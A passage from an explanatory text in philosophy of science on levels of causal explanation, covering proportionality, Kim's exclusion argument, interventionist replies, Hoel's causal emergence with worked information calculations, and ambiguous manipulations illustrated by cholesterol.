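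### Knowing which differences don't matter

Unlike a list of details, a high-level explanation seems to show which details are irrelevant. The philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrated this with a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was scarlet" seems true, but it also suggests, wrongly, that the pigeon would have ignored a maroon target. "It pecked because the target was red" is better.

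Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect if it is specific enough to produce the effect but no more specific than that. As Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reports the exact definition, a property $C$ is proportional to an effect $E$ if and only if:

- for any more general property that includes $C$, if that property had been present without $C$, $E$ would not have occurred;
- for any more specific form of $C$, if $C$ had been present without that form, $E$ would still have occurred.

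Scarlet fails the first condition, because a red target that wasn't scarlet would still have made the pigeon peck. Red passes both conditions, because the pigeon would not have pecked a target of some other colour but would have pecked a red target of a different shade.

Whether a low-level explanation includes this information depends on what we mean by "low-level explanation". The term could mean a record of one episode, in which light of certain wavelengths entered the pigeon's eye, certain nerve cells fired and its head moved. That record doesn't include the information, because it contains nothing about maroon targets.

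A low-level explanation could also be a model that covers every case. For example, a table could list 1,000 shades, with "peck" beside the 150 that are red and "no peck" beside the other 850. The table is complete, but readers have to notice for themselves that the 150 shades are exactly the red ones. Woodward concludes that a model of this kind captures the pigeon's behaviour as fully as the claim about red does, though less concisely.

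Woodward's general term for what makes the shorter description possible is conditional irrelevance. Suppose that $y$ is a detailed state of a system, $f(y)$ is the corresponding high-level state, and $E(y)$ is the outcome we want to explain. The remaining details are irrelevant, given the high-level state, if

$$f(y) = f(y') \;\Rightarrow\; E(y) = E(y')$$

for all detailed states $y$ and $y'$. (Woodward also requires that both the high-level and the low-level variables make a difference to the outcome when considered on their own.) In the example, $y$ is the exact shade, $f(y)$ is whether it is red, and $E(y)$ is whether the pigeon pecks.

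This is a much stronger condition than multiple realisation. Total blood cholesterol, for example, is multiply realised but doesn't meet it. Gases very nearly do, because once the temperature, pressure and volume are fixed, almost any arrangement of the molecules leads to the same large-scale behaviour. The physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, whom Woodward quotes, point out that without this kind of insensitivity, engineers would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer.

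A mechanist can reply that the complete low-level theory itself implies that these details are irrelevant. Woodward agrees that such a theory includes all the information about what would happen in other circumstances. The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of containment.

Even if a phenomenon follows from a low-level theory, that doesn't show that the theory already provides the explanation. Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity, the ability of some materials to conduct electricity without resistance, although he had helped create the fundamental theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing what superconductivity depends on. Woodward compares the difference between having the fundamental theory and having the explanation to the difference between knowing that a proof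 exists and producing it.

The reply also doesn't show that the high-level explanation is incomplete, because replacing "red" with the exact shade doesn't help explain why the pigeon pecked rather than not. Woodward claims only that when the extra details are irrelevant, the high-level explanation is no worse than the low-level one would be, even if someone could write the low-level one down.

### Merging details badly

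Franklin-Hall (2016) argued in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that proportionality cannot pick out the right level. One counterexample uses a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable satisfies Woodward's earlier definition of proportionality, but it gives no information about any other colour. Another merges every possible cause of pecking (a red target, food, a tickle under the chin or electrical stimulation of the brain) into one. Franklin-Hall objects that an explanation this general gives too little information about what actually made the pigeon peck.

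Woodward accepts that the scarlet-and-cyan variable refutes the earlier definition, and replaces that definition with a rule for comparing explanations. Other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that shows more of what the outcome depends on. By this rule, an explanation using red versus not red is better than one using the scarlet-and-cyan variable, and a model with separate variables for the target's colour, tickling and so on is better than one with the merged cause. A blindfold would stop a red target from having any effect without affecting the tickling, and only the model with separate variables can represent this.

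The reply seems right, and it shows that the amount of detail alone doesn't determine whether a high-level description is good. As Robertson and Wilson point out, dropping decimal places from a measurement makes a description less detailed, but we learn nothing from it. The low-level details may determine which of them can safely be merged, but we still have to discover which those are.

Sometimes the lower-level details matter, and then mechanists are right to want them. Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about the brain affect many psychological phenomena even when all the psychological variables are fixed. If so, an explanation that combines neural and psychological variables will be better than a purely psychological one. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows a higher level to be partly autonomous, meaning that only some lower-level details matter.

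### Why the brain integrates

A different challenge to the view comes from Marr's computational level, the account of what a system computes and why that suits its task. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that most commentators have neglected the "why". Their example is a network in the brainstem that helps to control eye movements. It receives signals that represent how fast the eyes are moving and produces signals that represent where they should point. To do this, it computes an integral, adding up velocity over time:

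$$\text{new position} = \text{old position} + \int \text{velocity}\; dt$$

An eye that turns at 200 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds moves 10 degrees, so the network's output should change by an amount that represents 10 degrees. The network integrates because the eye's position is the integral of its velocity. If the network factorised numbers instead, the eyes would point in the wrong direction.

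A description of every molecule in the brainstem cells could still leave out this fact about eyes. Marr's theory of how we see edges also relies on a fact that a complete description of the cells involved could leave out. Early stages of vision detect places where the light reaching the eye changes sharply, which is useful because such changes often occur along the boundaries of objects, and those boundaries are outside the head.

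Siegel and Craver argue, as mechanists, that the main value of a computational description is to state precisely what needs explaining. Saying that the network integrates doesn't explain how it integrates, just as saying that a sleeping pill has a "dormitive virtue" doesn't explain how it makes people sleep. That is correct about the "what" half of Marr's computational level, but the "why" half doesn't restate the network's behaviour, because it cites a fact about something else.

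Siegel and Craver also distinguish explaining how something works from explaining how it came about. The kidney's parts explain how it regulates the blood's concentration, and evolution explains how it came to do so. A mechanist could treat Marr's "why" the same way, perhaps by saying that animals whose networks integrated correctly could aim their eyes and so tended to survive. This is a reasonable account of where the fact about eyes belongs, but a mechanist who gives it concedes that the computational account contains something that the description of the network does not.

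A mechanist who wants to maintain that the low-level description contains the high-level one has to extend the low-level description to include the eyes, the muscles that move them and the objects they look at. The extended description includes the relation between velocity and position, though not explicitly, but it now covers a larger system. McClamrock distinguished making a description coarser from adding context to it, and this explanation depends on the added context.

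Another difficulty is that a system can fail at its task. If the network's output fades too quickly, the eyes drift back towards the centre. A physical description can give the speed of the drift, but calling it an error requires some standard of what the network should do. Rumana thinks the dispute about mechanism sketches depends entirely on where this standard comes from. If a task is just what a mechanism does, or has the function of doing, then functional analysis may add nothing to a mechanistic explanation. It does add something if the situation itself determines which responses are correct.

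In Sternberg's memory test, the situation seems to determine the right answer. "Yes" is correct because of what was on the list and what the experimenter asked, regardless of what happened in the participant's brain. It is less clear what sets the standard of correctness for a brainstem network, because nobody has given it a task.

### Money, jade and switches

Jerry Fodor's 1974 argument concerns the vocabularies of the "special sciences", Fodor's name for the sciences above physics. One example is Gresham's law in economics, often summarised as "bad money drives out good". If coins with the same face value contain different amounts of silver, people tend to spend those with less and keep the others.

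The general law about money applies to payments, and people have made payments with coins, banknotes, strings of shells and signatures on cheques. Let $S$ be a kind of event in economics and $P_1, P_2, \dots, P_n$ the kinds of physical event that can realise it:

$$S \text{ occurs whenever } P_1 \text{ or } P_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } P_n \text{ occurs}$$

Every payment is a physical event, but Fodor argued that a long "or" statement listing the physical forms payments can take doesn't pick out a kind that appears in any law of physics. He concluded that translating an economic law into physical terms need not produce a physical law. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn held a similar view about explanations of the mind. As Kersten, West and Brook describe it in *Leveling the Field*, different vocabularies capture different regularities, and some generalisations can be stated only at one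 level.

Two payments illustrate the problem for containment. If we delete details from the physical descriptions of a coin changing hands and of somebody signing a cheque until only what they share is left, we get something like "a person moved an object". That description also fits passing the salt, which isn't a payment.

Jaegwon Kim replied that a kind with very different realisers is a poor basis for laws. What we call jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They look alike and are both tough, but findings about one may not apply to the other. For example, jadeite has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, while nephrite's is closer to 3.0. Kim worried that psychological and economic kinds would be like jade in this respect.

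Conditional irrelevance explains why this reply works for some generalisations and not others. Whether a sample of jade is jadeite or nephrite affects its density, so density measurements of jadeite don't carry over to nephrite. But whether a customer pays with a 10-dollar note or 10 one-dollar coins doesn't affect how much money the customer has left. Rumana likewise accepts, against Kim, that a functional generalisation can hold across different realisers.

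The mechanist can reply better by looking for a shared organisation. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a circuit in which each of two components inhibits the other. The biologist John Tyson and colleagues often found this arrangement in networks that regulate genes. Using computational models, they showed that over a wide range of conditions it can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input falls to a much lower level. A diagram of the circuit doesn't specify what the components are made of. So removing details from two such switches leaves something informative in common, and containment holds.

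This works less well for money, because people accept both coins and cheques as payment even though the two have no internal organisation in common. A mechanist could instead study how those people are organised, but describing who accepts what in exchange for what is already economics. As with the eye movements, the low-level description has to include the surroundings.

Filling in the details can make a general explanation worse. Adding "by cheque" to a law about payments makes the law narrower, even though the same detail would make an account of one payment more complete. Similarly, the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, would hold even in a world whose molecules obeyed Newton's mechanics rather than quantum mechanics. Brad Weslake goes further and argues that this wider scope makes the law a better explanation than a quantum-mechanical one.

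Woodward is unconvinced. The law would also hold if little men carried the molecules around in the right pattern, but knowing this adds nothing to our understanding of real gases. The important fact is that the law depends only on some general features of the molecules, which real gases have. Physicists can also derive the irrelevance of the other details from the low-level theory, so the wider scope of a high-level law doesn't refute containment either.

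### Consistency without containment

A limited form of containment survives these objections. Leaving aside the question of what makes a response correct, a complete low-level description of a system and its surroundings, together with the laws of nature, settles every causal fact in the high-level explanation. But this is not much more than supervenience. It gives no reason to think that high-level explanations are incomplete, or that somebody with the low-level description would know which details to delete. (Whether a high-level property can still be a cause, if the low-level facts settle everything, is a separate dispute.)

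A high-level explanation can be consistent with a low-level one without being contained in it. If somebody derives the high-level explanation from a true low-level one only by removing details, the two must agree. But scientists rarely work in this order. Psychologists had theories of memory long before anyone could check them against brain cells, and an explanation proposed before the mechanism is known can be wrong.

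The explanations can also be consistent if neither contains the other. The computational account of eye movements includes a fact about eyes that the description of the brainstem cells lacks, and that description includes much that the computational account lacks. Both have implications for the network's output. After a signal for 200 degrees per second lasting 0.05 seconds, the output should change by an amount that represents 10 degrees. If recordings from the cells show a change of 10 degrees, the accounts agree on this point. If they show 6 degrees, either the network doesn't integrate accurately or the recordings are wrong.

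A blog post, *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, raises the harder question of how far psychological and neural models can differ about causal structure, and how to reconcile them when they do. Suppose neuroscientists recorded from the circuits that make the comparisons in Sternberg's test, and found that the comparisons stop at the first match but the answer always comes after a fixed delay. This would produce the same response times as checking the whole list. It would still contradict Sternberg's explanation, in which the comparisons continue after a match, whether or not that explanation is a sketch of a mechanism.

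## Can a higher-level property be a cause if the lower level already does the work?

Jennie wants a peach and reaches for one. Her wanting supervenes on the state of her brain, and that brain state produces the nerve signals that move her arm. If the signals are enough to move her arm, it is hard to see what her wanting contributes to the movement. Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument. His examples concern minds, but similar reasoning casts doubt on whether temperature, money and software can be causes.

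### Kim's argument

Kim's target was nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sets out the argument, which has four premises:

- Supervenience: mental properties supervene on physical ones.
- Completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
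- Distinctness: mental properties, such as wanting a peach, are not identical to physical properties.
- Exclusion: an event has only one sufficient cause at a time, except in cases of genuine overdetermination, as when lightning and a dropped match set fire to a house at the same moment.

Let $M$ be Jennie's wanting, $P$ the brain state on which it supervenes, and $P^*$ the movement of her arm. By completeness, $P^*$ has a sufficient physical cause, which Kim takes to be $P$. Suppose that $M$ causes $P^*$ too. By distinctness, $M$ and $P$ are then two causes of one event. The case is unlike the burning house, because lightning and matches are independent of each other, whereas $P$ brings $M$ with it. So exclusion allows only one of the two, and completeness requires that it be $P$. (Kim reads exclusion strictly, so that a sufficient cause leaves no room even for a partial one.)

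The argument also rules out $M$ as a cause of other mental states, such as Jennie's later enjoyment of the peach. That enjoyment supervenes on a brain state, which is enough to guarantee it. $M$ could cause the enjoyment only by causing the brain state, and the argument has already ruled that out. Mendola (2022) states the argument's conclusion in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*: if physicalism is true, mental properties are causes only when they are identical to physical ones. A physicalist who rejects the identity therefore has to accept that wanting a peach never causes anyone to act.

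Conservation laws in physics and the success of neuroscience in tracing behaviour to the brain support completeness, and multiple realisation supports distinctness. Exclusion is less secure. One of Kim's arguments for it is that people act on their wants and beliefs hundreds of times a day, and it would be an incredible coincidence if each action had two sufficient causes. But supervenience removes the coincidence, because $M$ must be present whenever $P$ is.

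Another argument is that if $P$ supplies all the push the arm needs, an extra push from $M$ would either move the arm too far or do nothing. This argument relies on Kim's picture of a cause as something that produces its effect. Kim denied that the problem needed much theory, saying that it "arises from the very notion of causal explanation" (quoted in Beakley 2002, *Kim on Causal Exclusion*). *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* (Raatikainen 2018) reviews different theories of causation and concludes that the argument and its premises do not fit well with any systematic theory.

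The argument may also prove too much. In "Exclusion Excluded", a chapter in Robertson and Wilson's collection, Brad Weslake points out that physics is complete with respect to biology in much the same way as it is to psychology. If the argument rules out wanting as a cause, it also rules out genes and cells. Weslake credits Ned Block with a further objection: if physics has no lowest level, every cause has a more detailed competing cause below it, so nothing at any level would have causal power. This is a reason to suspect that a premise is false, but it doesn't show what is wrong with it.

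### Must the low level stay fixed?

For an interventionist, Jennie's wanting causes her to reach if some intervention on the wanting would change whether she reaches. Such an intervention seems easy to make, since someone could convince her that the peach is rotten. Under this definition, one cause doesn't exclude another, so both the wanting and the brain state could be causes.

The emphasis on interventions also deals with one of Kim's counterexamples to simpler theories, in which a cut in a screen seems to depend on the knife's shadow. Erasing the shadow with a second lamp would not prevent the cut, so the shadow does not count as a cause.

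Michael Baumgartner replied that interventionism leads to exclusion even without Kim's exclusion premise or completeness. On Woodward's original definition, an intervention on Jennie's wanting must affect her arm only through the wanting and not alter other causes of the movement. But anything that changes the wanting also changes the brain state, which is another cause of the movement. So nothing counts as an intervention on the wanting, and therefore the wanting causes nothing. By the same reasoning, a gas's temperature would have no effect on a thermometer.

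Woodward answers that an intervention on a higher-level property need not hold its supervenience base fixed. The rule about other causes guards against confounders, which are factors that could produce the result while the supposed cause does nothing, as air pressure does in the barometer example. An experimenter can hold air pressure steady, but nobody could hold Jennie's brain state steady while changing a want that supervenes on it.

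Ordinary science works this way. Vera Hoffmann-Kolss, also writing in Robertson and Wilson's collection, gives the example of a variable for whether more than 70 millimetres of rain fell on a region in a summer month. It would be pointless to test whether this variable affects a plant's growth by varying it while holding the exact rainfall constant. We can also always define new variables that are logically tied to an old one, and if all of them had to stay fixed, no variable could be a cause.

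Weslake reaches a similar result by allowing two variables in the same causal model only if they could in principle be set independently to any combination of values. Assuming $P$ guarantees $M$, nobody could give Jennie the brain state without the wanting, so no model contains both. Weslake then changes the definition of an intervention so that only routes and causes that can appear in a model with the variables under test count as rivals. The brain state can't appear in a model with the wanting, so it doesn't prevent an intervention on the wanting.

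This does not make it trivially easy for mental states to be causes. Dualists think that a mind could vary while the brain stays the same. On their view, $M$ and $P$ can therefore appear in one model, and a fair test would hold Jennie's brain fixed and change only her wanting. By completeness, her arm would then move exactly as before. So under Weslake's version of interventionism, mental causes escape exclusion if physicalism is true, but not if dualism is.

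### Loopholes in the interventionist reply

Hoffmann-Kolss argues that Woodward's exemption is hard to state without making it far too broad. Suppose people usually swallow a useless pill with a large glass of water, and the water relieves headaches. A test of the pill has to hold the water fixed. But we can define a variable, "match", that is 1 if a person takes both the pill and the water or neither, and 0 otherwise. "Match" and the water variable together determine whether the person took the pill, so the pill variable supervenes on both, and neither is redundant.

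Under a simple version of the exemption, experimenters would not have to hold the water fixed, so the useless pill would count as a headache cure. A similar trick works for almost any pair of variables. The obvious remedy is to ban contrived variables like "match", but Hoffmann-Kolss thinks any adequate ban will rest on strong metaphysical commitments, for example about which properties are natural. On Weslake's version, the water still counts as a confounder, because people can take the pill and the water independently. But Weslake agrees that interventionists need principled limits on which causal models suit a situation.

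Weslake also found a weakness in the interventionist reply. So far we have assumed that the brain state that moves Jennie's arm is enough to fix what she wants. Many nonreductive physicalists deny this, because they think the content of a mental state depends partly on the person's surroundings. If so, changing Jennie's surroundings can change what she wants without changing her brain, and this makes no difference to her arm. But if we hold her surroundings fixed, what she wants can change only if her brain does, and her arm may then move differently. In Woodward's theory, the wanting is a cause if it makes a difference in at least one model.

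But a pocket calculator passes the same test. The meaning of its symbols depends on its circuits and on how people interpret them. If we hold the interpretation fixed, the meaning can change only if the circuits change, and that may change the answer on the display. The test therefore implies that the meaning causes the displayed answer, which Weslake thinks is clearly wrong.

Interventionists can't ban all models of this form, because air causes a struck match to light even though changing everything in the air except the oxygen would make no difference. Weslake concludes that interventionists can consistently reject Kim's exclusion premise, but still have to explain why wanting a peach is more like the air than like the meaning of a calculator's symbols.

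### When the high level excludes the low level

Christian List and Peter Menzies reversed Kim's conclusion. They define a cause as a difference-maker, meaning that the effect would occur if the cause occurred and would not occur if the cause did not.

Suppose that Jennie's brain has four possible states. In states 1, 2 and 3 she wants the peach and reaches for it, and in state 4 she does neither. She is actually in state 1, which guarantees that she reaches. But if she had not been in state 1, she might well have been in state 2 or 3, which differ from it only slightly, and she would still have reached. Being in state 1 therefore doesn't make the difference to whether she reaches. If she had not wanted the peach, she would have been in state 4 and would not have reached, so her wanting does make the difference, and it excludes the more detailed brain state as the difference-maker.

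This result depends on which effect we want to explain. If each of the first three states moves her arm along a slightly different path, being in state 1 makes a difference to the exact path, and knowing only that she wants a peach isn't enough to predict it. This reasoning is close to Yablo's requirement that causes be proportional to their effects.

Critics object that if state 1 is not a cause, completeness fails, because the reaching no longer has a sufficient physical cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Menzies regarded the exclusion of physical causes as an advantage of the theory. State 1 is still sufficient in the sense that it guarantees the movement, but it isn't a cause in List and Menzies's sense. Kim could reply that difference-making is the wrong sense of "cause", and that what matters is which state produces the movement. So List and Menzies's argument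 does not refute Kim on his own terms, but it shows that a rule against double causation need not favour the lower level. Interventionists don't need such a rule. For them the brain state is a cause as well, because moving Jennie from state 1 to state 4 stops her reaching.

### Top-down causation

When Hal starts a tennis match, his muscle cells begin to use more glucose. The whole person seems to have acted on his own cells. Philosophers and scientists call this top-down causation, and it can seem mysterious because the cells are part of Hal.

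Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, explain such cases as ordinary causation at a single level combined with composition. Playing tennis consists partly of activity at the junctions between Hal's nerves and muscles. That activity makes his muscle cells break down ATP, a molecule that supplies energy. The product of this breakdown lets the chain of reactions that consumes glucose run faster. Every causal step runs from one part of Hal's body to another, and the only link between levels is composition.

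The same analysis works from the bottom up. When a general dies of a heart attack, the heart stops pumping, and the body's tissues run out of oxygen and stop functioning. Those failures are the general's death, so they don't cause it as a further event. A virus that kills a general, by contrast, is not part of the general's body, so this is a case of a small thing harming a large one.

Craver and Bechtel give several reasons not to call the relation between a whole and its parts causal. Most theories of causation require a cause and its effect to be distinct, and a whole is not distinct from its parts. Causal influence also usually runs in one direction, whereas any change in the parts is a change in the whole, and any change in the whole is a change in at least some of its parts. In their example, Ignatius pushes a cart full of hot dogs to a street corner. Paying him once for moving the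 cart and again for moving the hot dogs would be paying twice for the same work.

Experiments make it easy to confuse the parts of a mechanism with causes of what it does. Neuroscientists damage a brain region and see what the animal can no longer do, or give people a task and record which regions become active. In both cases the researcher changes one thing and observes another, as in a test for causes. But when the region is part of the mechanism that performs the task, the results are evidence about what the mechanism consists of.

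Craver and Bechtel assume that higher-level causes exist, so they do not answer Kim, who doubts whether Jennie's wanting does anything that her brain state has not already done. Their account does help to separate this doubt from the worry about a whole acting on its own parts. Jennie's arm is not a component of her wanting, so that worry does not arise if the wanting moves the arm.

### Can the macro-level carry more causal information?

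Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) argue in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* that a macro level can be causally stronger than the micro level that completely determines it. They call this causal emergence. They compare levels using effective information, which measures how much we learn about a system's next state by setting its present state.

To calculate it, we set the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and record the probabilities of what happens next. Averaging these gives an overall distribution $\bar P(Y)$ for the next state $Y$. We then measure how far each intervention moves the probabilities away from this average, and take the mean:

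$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \sum_{y} P(y \mid do(x))\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid do(x))}{\bar P(y)}$$

The result is in bits. It is highest when each state leads reliably to a different next state. Randomness lowers it, and so does having several states lead to the same next state.

Take a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to one of those three, each with probability 1/3, while state 4 stays put. If we set it to all four states equally often, each state is also equally likely to come next, with probability 1/4. Setting the system to state 1 raises the probability of each of the first three states from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$ bits. The same is true of states 2 and 3. Setting it to state 4 raises that state's probability from 1/4 to 1, which gives 2 bits. The mean is

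$$\frac{3 \times 0.415 + 2}{4} = 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

If we group states 1 to 3 into a single macro-state, A, and call state 4 B, a system in either macro-state always stays there. If we set the system to A half the time and B half the time, each intervention raises the probability of one outcome from 1/2 to 1, so the effective information is 1 bit. The macro-level seems to have gained 0.19 bits.

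But the interventions have changed too. Setting the system to each of the four micro-states equally often would put it in A three quarters of the time. If we keep those weights at the macro-level, setting the system to A gives 0.415 bits, setting it to B gives 2 bits, and the weighted mean is again 0.81. We can also use the macro-level's equal weights at the micro-level, by giving states 1 to 3 a weight of 1/6 each and state 4 a weight of 1/2. The four-state description then gives 1 bit as well.

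| Description | Weights of the interventions | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Four states | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Two groups | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Two groups | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Four states | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit |

The whole gain therefore comes from the changed distribution of interventions. This holds beyond the example, because a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that grouping states can never increase the information between cause and effect if the macro-level keeps the weights that the micro-level implies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* that keeping those weights is the correct choice.

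In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Erik Hoel (2026) defends choosing new weights at each level by pointing out that nobody testing whether a light switch controls a bulb would weight the switch's positions by the number of atoms involved. That is a reasonable description of how people run experiments. But choosing new weights means that the two figures in the original comparison measure different things, so the difference between 1 bit and 0.81 bits does not show that grouping the states created any causal power.

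### Critics and later versions

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, praise the theory for being precise enough to criticise, but object to its reliance on uniform averages. The theory gives equal weight to each macro-state, and to each micro-state within a macro-state. Setting a thermostat to 80°F, for example, counts as an equal mixture of all the molecular states with that temperature, including some with very uneven energies. A real intervention would put the room into one particular state. And if one micro-state leaves an animal alive while another in the same group kills it, the average describes a half-dead animal, which neither micro-state produces.

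Eberhardt and Lee show that maximising effective information can group micro-states with different effects, which makes interventions on the group ambiguous. They also found that leaving a variable out of a model and then grouping the states can give a different result from doing these steps in the reverse order. They therefore think the theory introduces features that belong to the modelling method rather than to the system.

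The philosopher Joe Dewhurst argues that effective information supports only an epistemic form of causal emergence. On this view, a macro-level intervention can be more informative for an investigator without giving the macro level any causal power of its own. This fits the four-state example, where the system behaves identically in every row of the table and only the choice of interventions varies.

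Proponents reply that causal emergence does not depend on a single measure or intervention distribution. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) tested several measures of causation with different intervention distributions and found instances of causal emergence with all of them. Hoel concedes that a theory of causal emergence should not rely on the assumptions behind effective information, and proposes a new version, Causal Emergence 2.0.

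One form of the new measure combines determinism, which is how predictable the next state is, with specificity, which is how far different states lead to different places. Together they amount to the information between cause and effect divided by the most that a system with $n$ states could carry:

$$\text{causal strength} = \frac{\text{information}}{\log_2 n}$$

In the four-state example, this is 0.81/2 = 0.41 at the micro-level and, with the weights 3/4 and 1/4, 0.81/1 = 0.81 at the macro-level. So the new measure finds a gain even when the weights stay the same, but only because the maximum has fallen from 2 bits to 1. The amount of information is still 0.81 bits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of the field, explains that researchers often divide by the maximum to compare systems of different sizes. That is a sensible way to measure efficiency, but a higher share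 of a smaller maximum does not mean that the macro-level does more.

Hoel also makes a better case with a simpler pair of quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect without it. Suppose the effect is that the four-state system is in group A at the next step. State 1 always leads to A, so its sufficiency is 1. But states 2 and 3 also lead there. If the system is equally likely to be in any of the three states other than state 1, it ends up in A with probability 2/3, so the necessity of state 1 is only 1/3. Being in A has a sufficiency and a necessity of 1, however likely each state is. This is a numerical version of List and Menzies's argument, and it does not depend on a special choice of interventions.

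Causal Emergence 2.0 also treats exclusion differently. The original theory picked out the single level with the most effective information, and Hoel says that this reversed Kim's argument, since the macro-level could exclude the micro-level. The new version instead merges states step by step and assigns each level the causal strength it adds. In one example with eight states, the strength rises from 0.66 at the micro-level to 1 once four states with identical effects are grouped together. The theory assigns 0.66 to the micro-level and divides the remaining 0.34 among the higher levels.

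The macro-level gains no causal strength if every micro-state leads with certainty to its own unique successor, because the micro-level then already has the maximum strength. Newton's laws for an isolated gas are an example. Hoel answers that most causal models in science contain noise or several causes with the same effect, and that a model free of both might have to cover the entire universe, leaving nobody outside it to intervene.

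A higher-level property can be what makes the difference even when the lower level has no noise. If states 1, 2 and 3, grouped as A, follow one another in a fixed cycle and state 4 always leads back to itself, the micro-level is perfectly predictable and grouping brings no gain on Hoel's measure. Yet being in state 1 in particular makes no difference to whether the system stays in A, since states 2 and 3 would have kept it there too.

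## When does a causal claim at one level correspond to one at another?

A doctor who warns a patient that high cholesterol causes heart disease is making a claim about a macro-level variable. To show what goes wrong when that variable combines harmful LDL with protective HDL, Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, invented some figures:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
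|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Suppose a doctor wants to set a patient's total cholesterol to medium. One drug does this by producing high HDL and low LDL, which brings the risk to 10%. Another does it by producing low HDL and high LDL, which brings the risk to 80%. "Set total cholesterol to medium" therefore does not specify a single intervention, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

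Observational data don't reveal the problem. In their invented population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Of the people with a medium total, 61% have heart disease, a figure that neither drug would produce. A randomised trial could also mislead, because it would give the figure only for the drug it used, and its results wouldn't show that another drug might have the opposite effect. If we don't know which drug will be used, the most informative answer is "10% or 80%".

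Whether a manipulation is ambiguous also depends on which effect is being considered. In a variant of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 30% at a medium total however that total comes about. The claim about heart disease is then unambiguous. But the two drugs would still have different effects on a second disease, which 90% of people with high HDL get and only 20% of people with low HDL get.

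Doctors no longer take it for granted that HDL protects the heart. In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) studied a gene variant that raises HDL cholesterol and leaves other known risk factors about the same. People inherit such variants more or less at random, so comparing carriers with non-carriers is a little like a randomised experiment. Based on the usual correlation between HDL and heart attacks, the extra HDL should have cut carriers' risk by 13%, but it made no detectable difference (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). Variants that raise LDL cholesterol did increase the risk.

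Drug trials support the same conclusion. Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *HDL and cardiovascular disease* that drugs that substantially raised HDL cholesterol failed to reduce cardiovascular disease. One such drug, anacetrapib, did reduce it modestly, but *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy* attributes the benefit to a fall in the other kinds of cholesterol. Low HDL still helps doctors identify patients at risk, much as a barometer helps predict storms. *Association Between HDL Cholesterol Changes and Cardiovascular Event Risk* notes that the Japanese guidelines do not treat HDL cholesterol alone as a target for drugs.

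Total cholesterol is still ambiguous even if HDL has no effect. In the table, a medium total would then mean a risk of 40% when it comes from HDL and 80% when it comes from LDL. HDL cholesterol may be ambiguous too. Wang and Zhang report that researchers have turned their attention to how well HDL particles function, and two treatments could raise HDL cholesterol equally but affect that function differently.

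### Two routes to one answer

Rubenstein and colleagues turned the lesson of the cholesterol studies into a definition. Each of their causal models includes rules and a list of permitted interventions. In one example, a room has a window and two light bulbs, and the light switch is out of reach. Someone in the room can remove either bulb or both, but can't turn a bulb on, so the list contains only the removals and doing nothing.

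To compare a low-level model with a high-level one, we need two maps. The map $\tau$ translates states, for instance by turning a list of molecular velocities into a temperature. The map $\omega$ translates interventions. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every permitted low-level intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_H^{\,do(\omega(i))}$$

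Here $P_L^{\,do(i)}$ gives the probability of each low-level state after intervention $i$. Applying $\tau$ to it means translating every state and adding up the probabilities of states with the same translation. The right-hand side gives the high-level model's own probabilities after the translated intervention. A diagram shows the two routes:

$$\begin{array}{ccc}
\text{high-level model} & \xrightarrow{\;\;\omega(i)\;\;} & \text{high-level outcome} \\
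{\scriptstyle \tau}\,\uparrow & & \uparrow\,{\scriptstyle \tau} \\
\text{low-level model} & \xrightarrow{\;\;\;\;i\;\;\;\;} & \text{low-level outcome}
\end{array}$$

From the bottom left of the square, we can either intervene on the low-level model and then translate the outcome, or translate first and then intervene on the high-level model. The square commutes if both routes always give the same result. It does not commute for the heated bottle of gas, because the simulation gave 34 degrees and the high-level rule gave 30.

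Total cholesterol fails this test whatever rule we choose for the high-level model. Let $\tau$ add up the two kinds of cholesterol and keep heart disease as it is. "High HDL, low LDL" and "low HDL, high LDL" both fix the total at medium, so $\omega$ has to translate both as "set the total to medium". The high-level model assigns one risk to that intervention, so it can't match both the 10% and 80% risks that the two low-level interventions produce.

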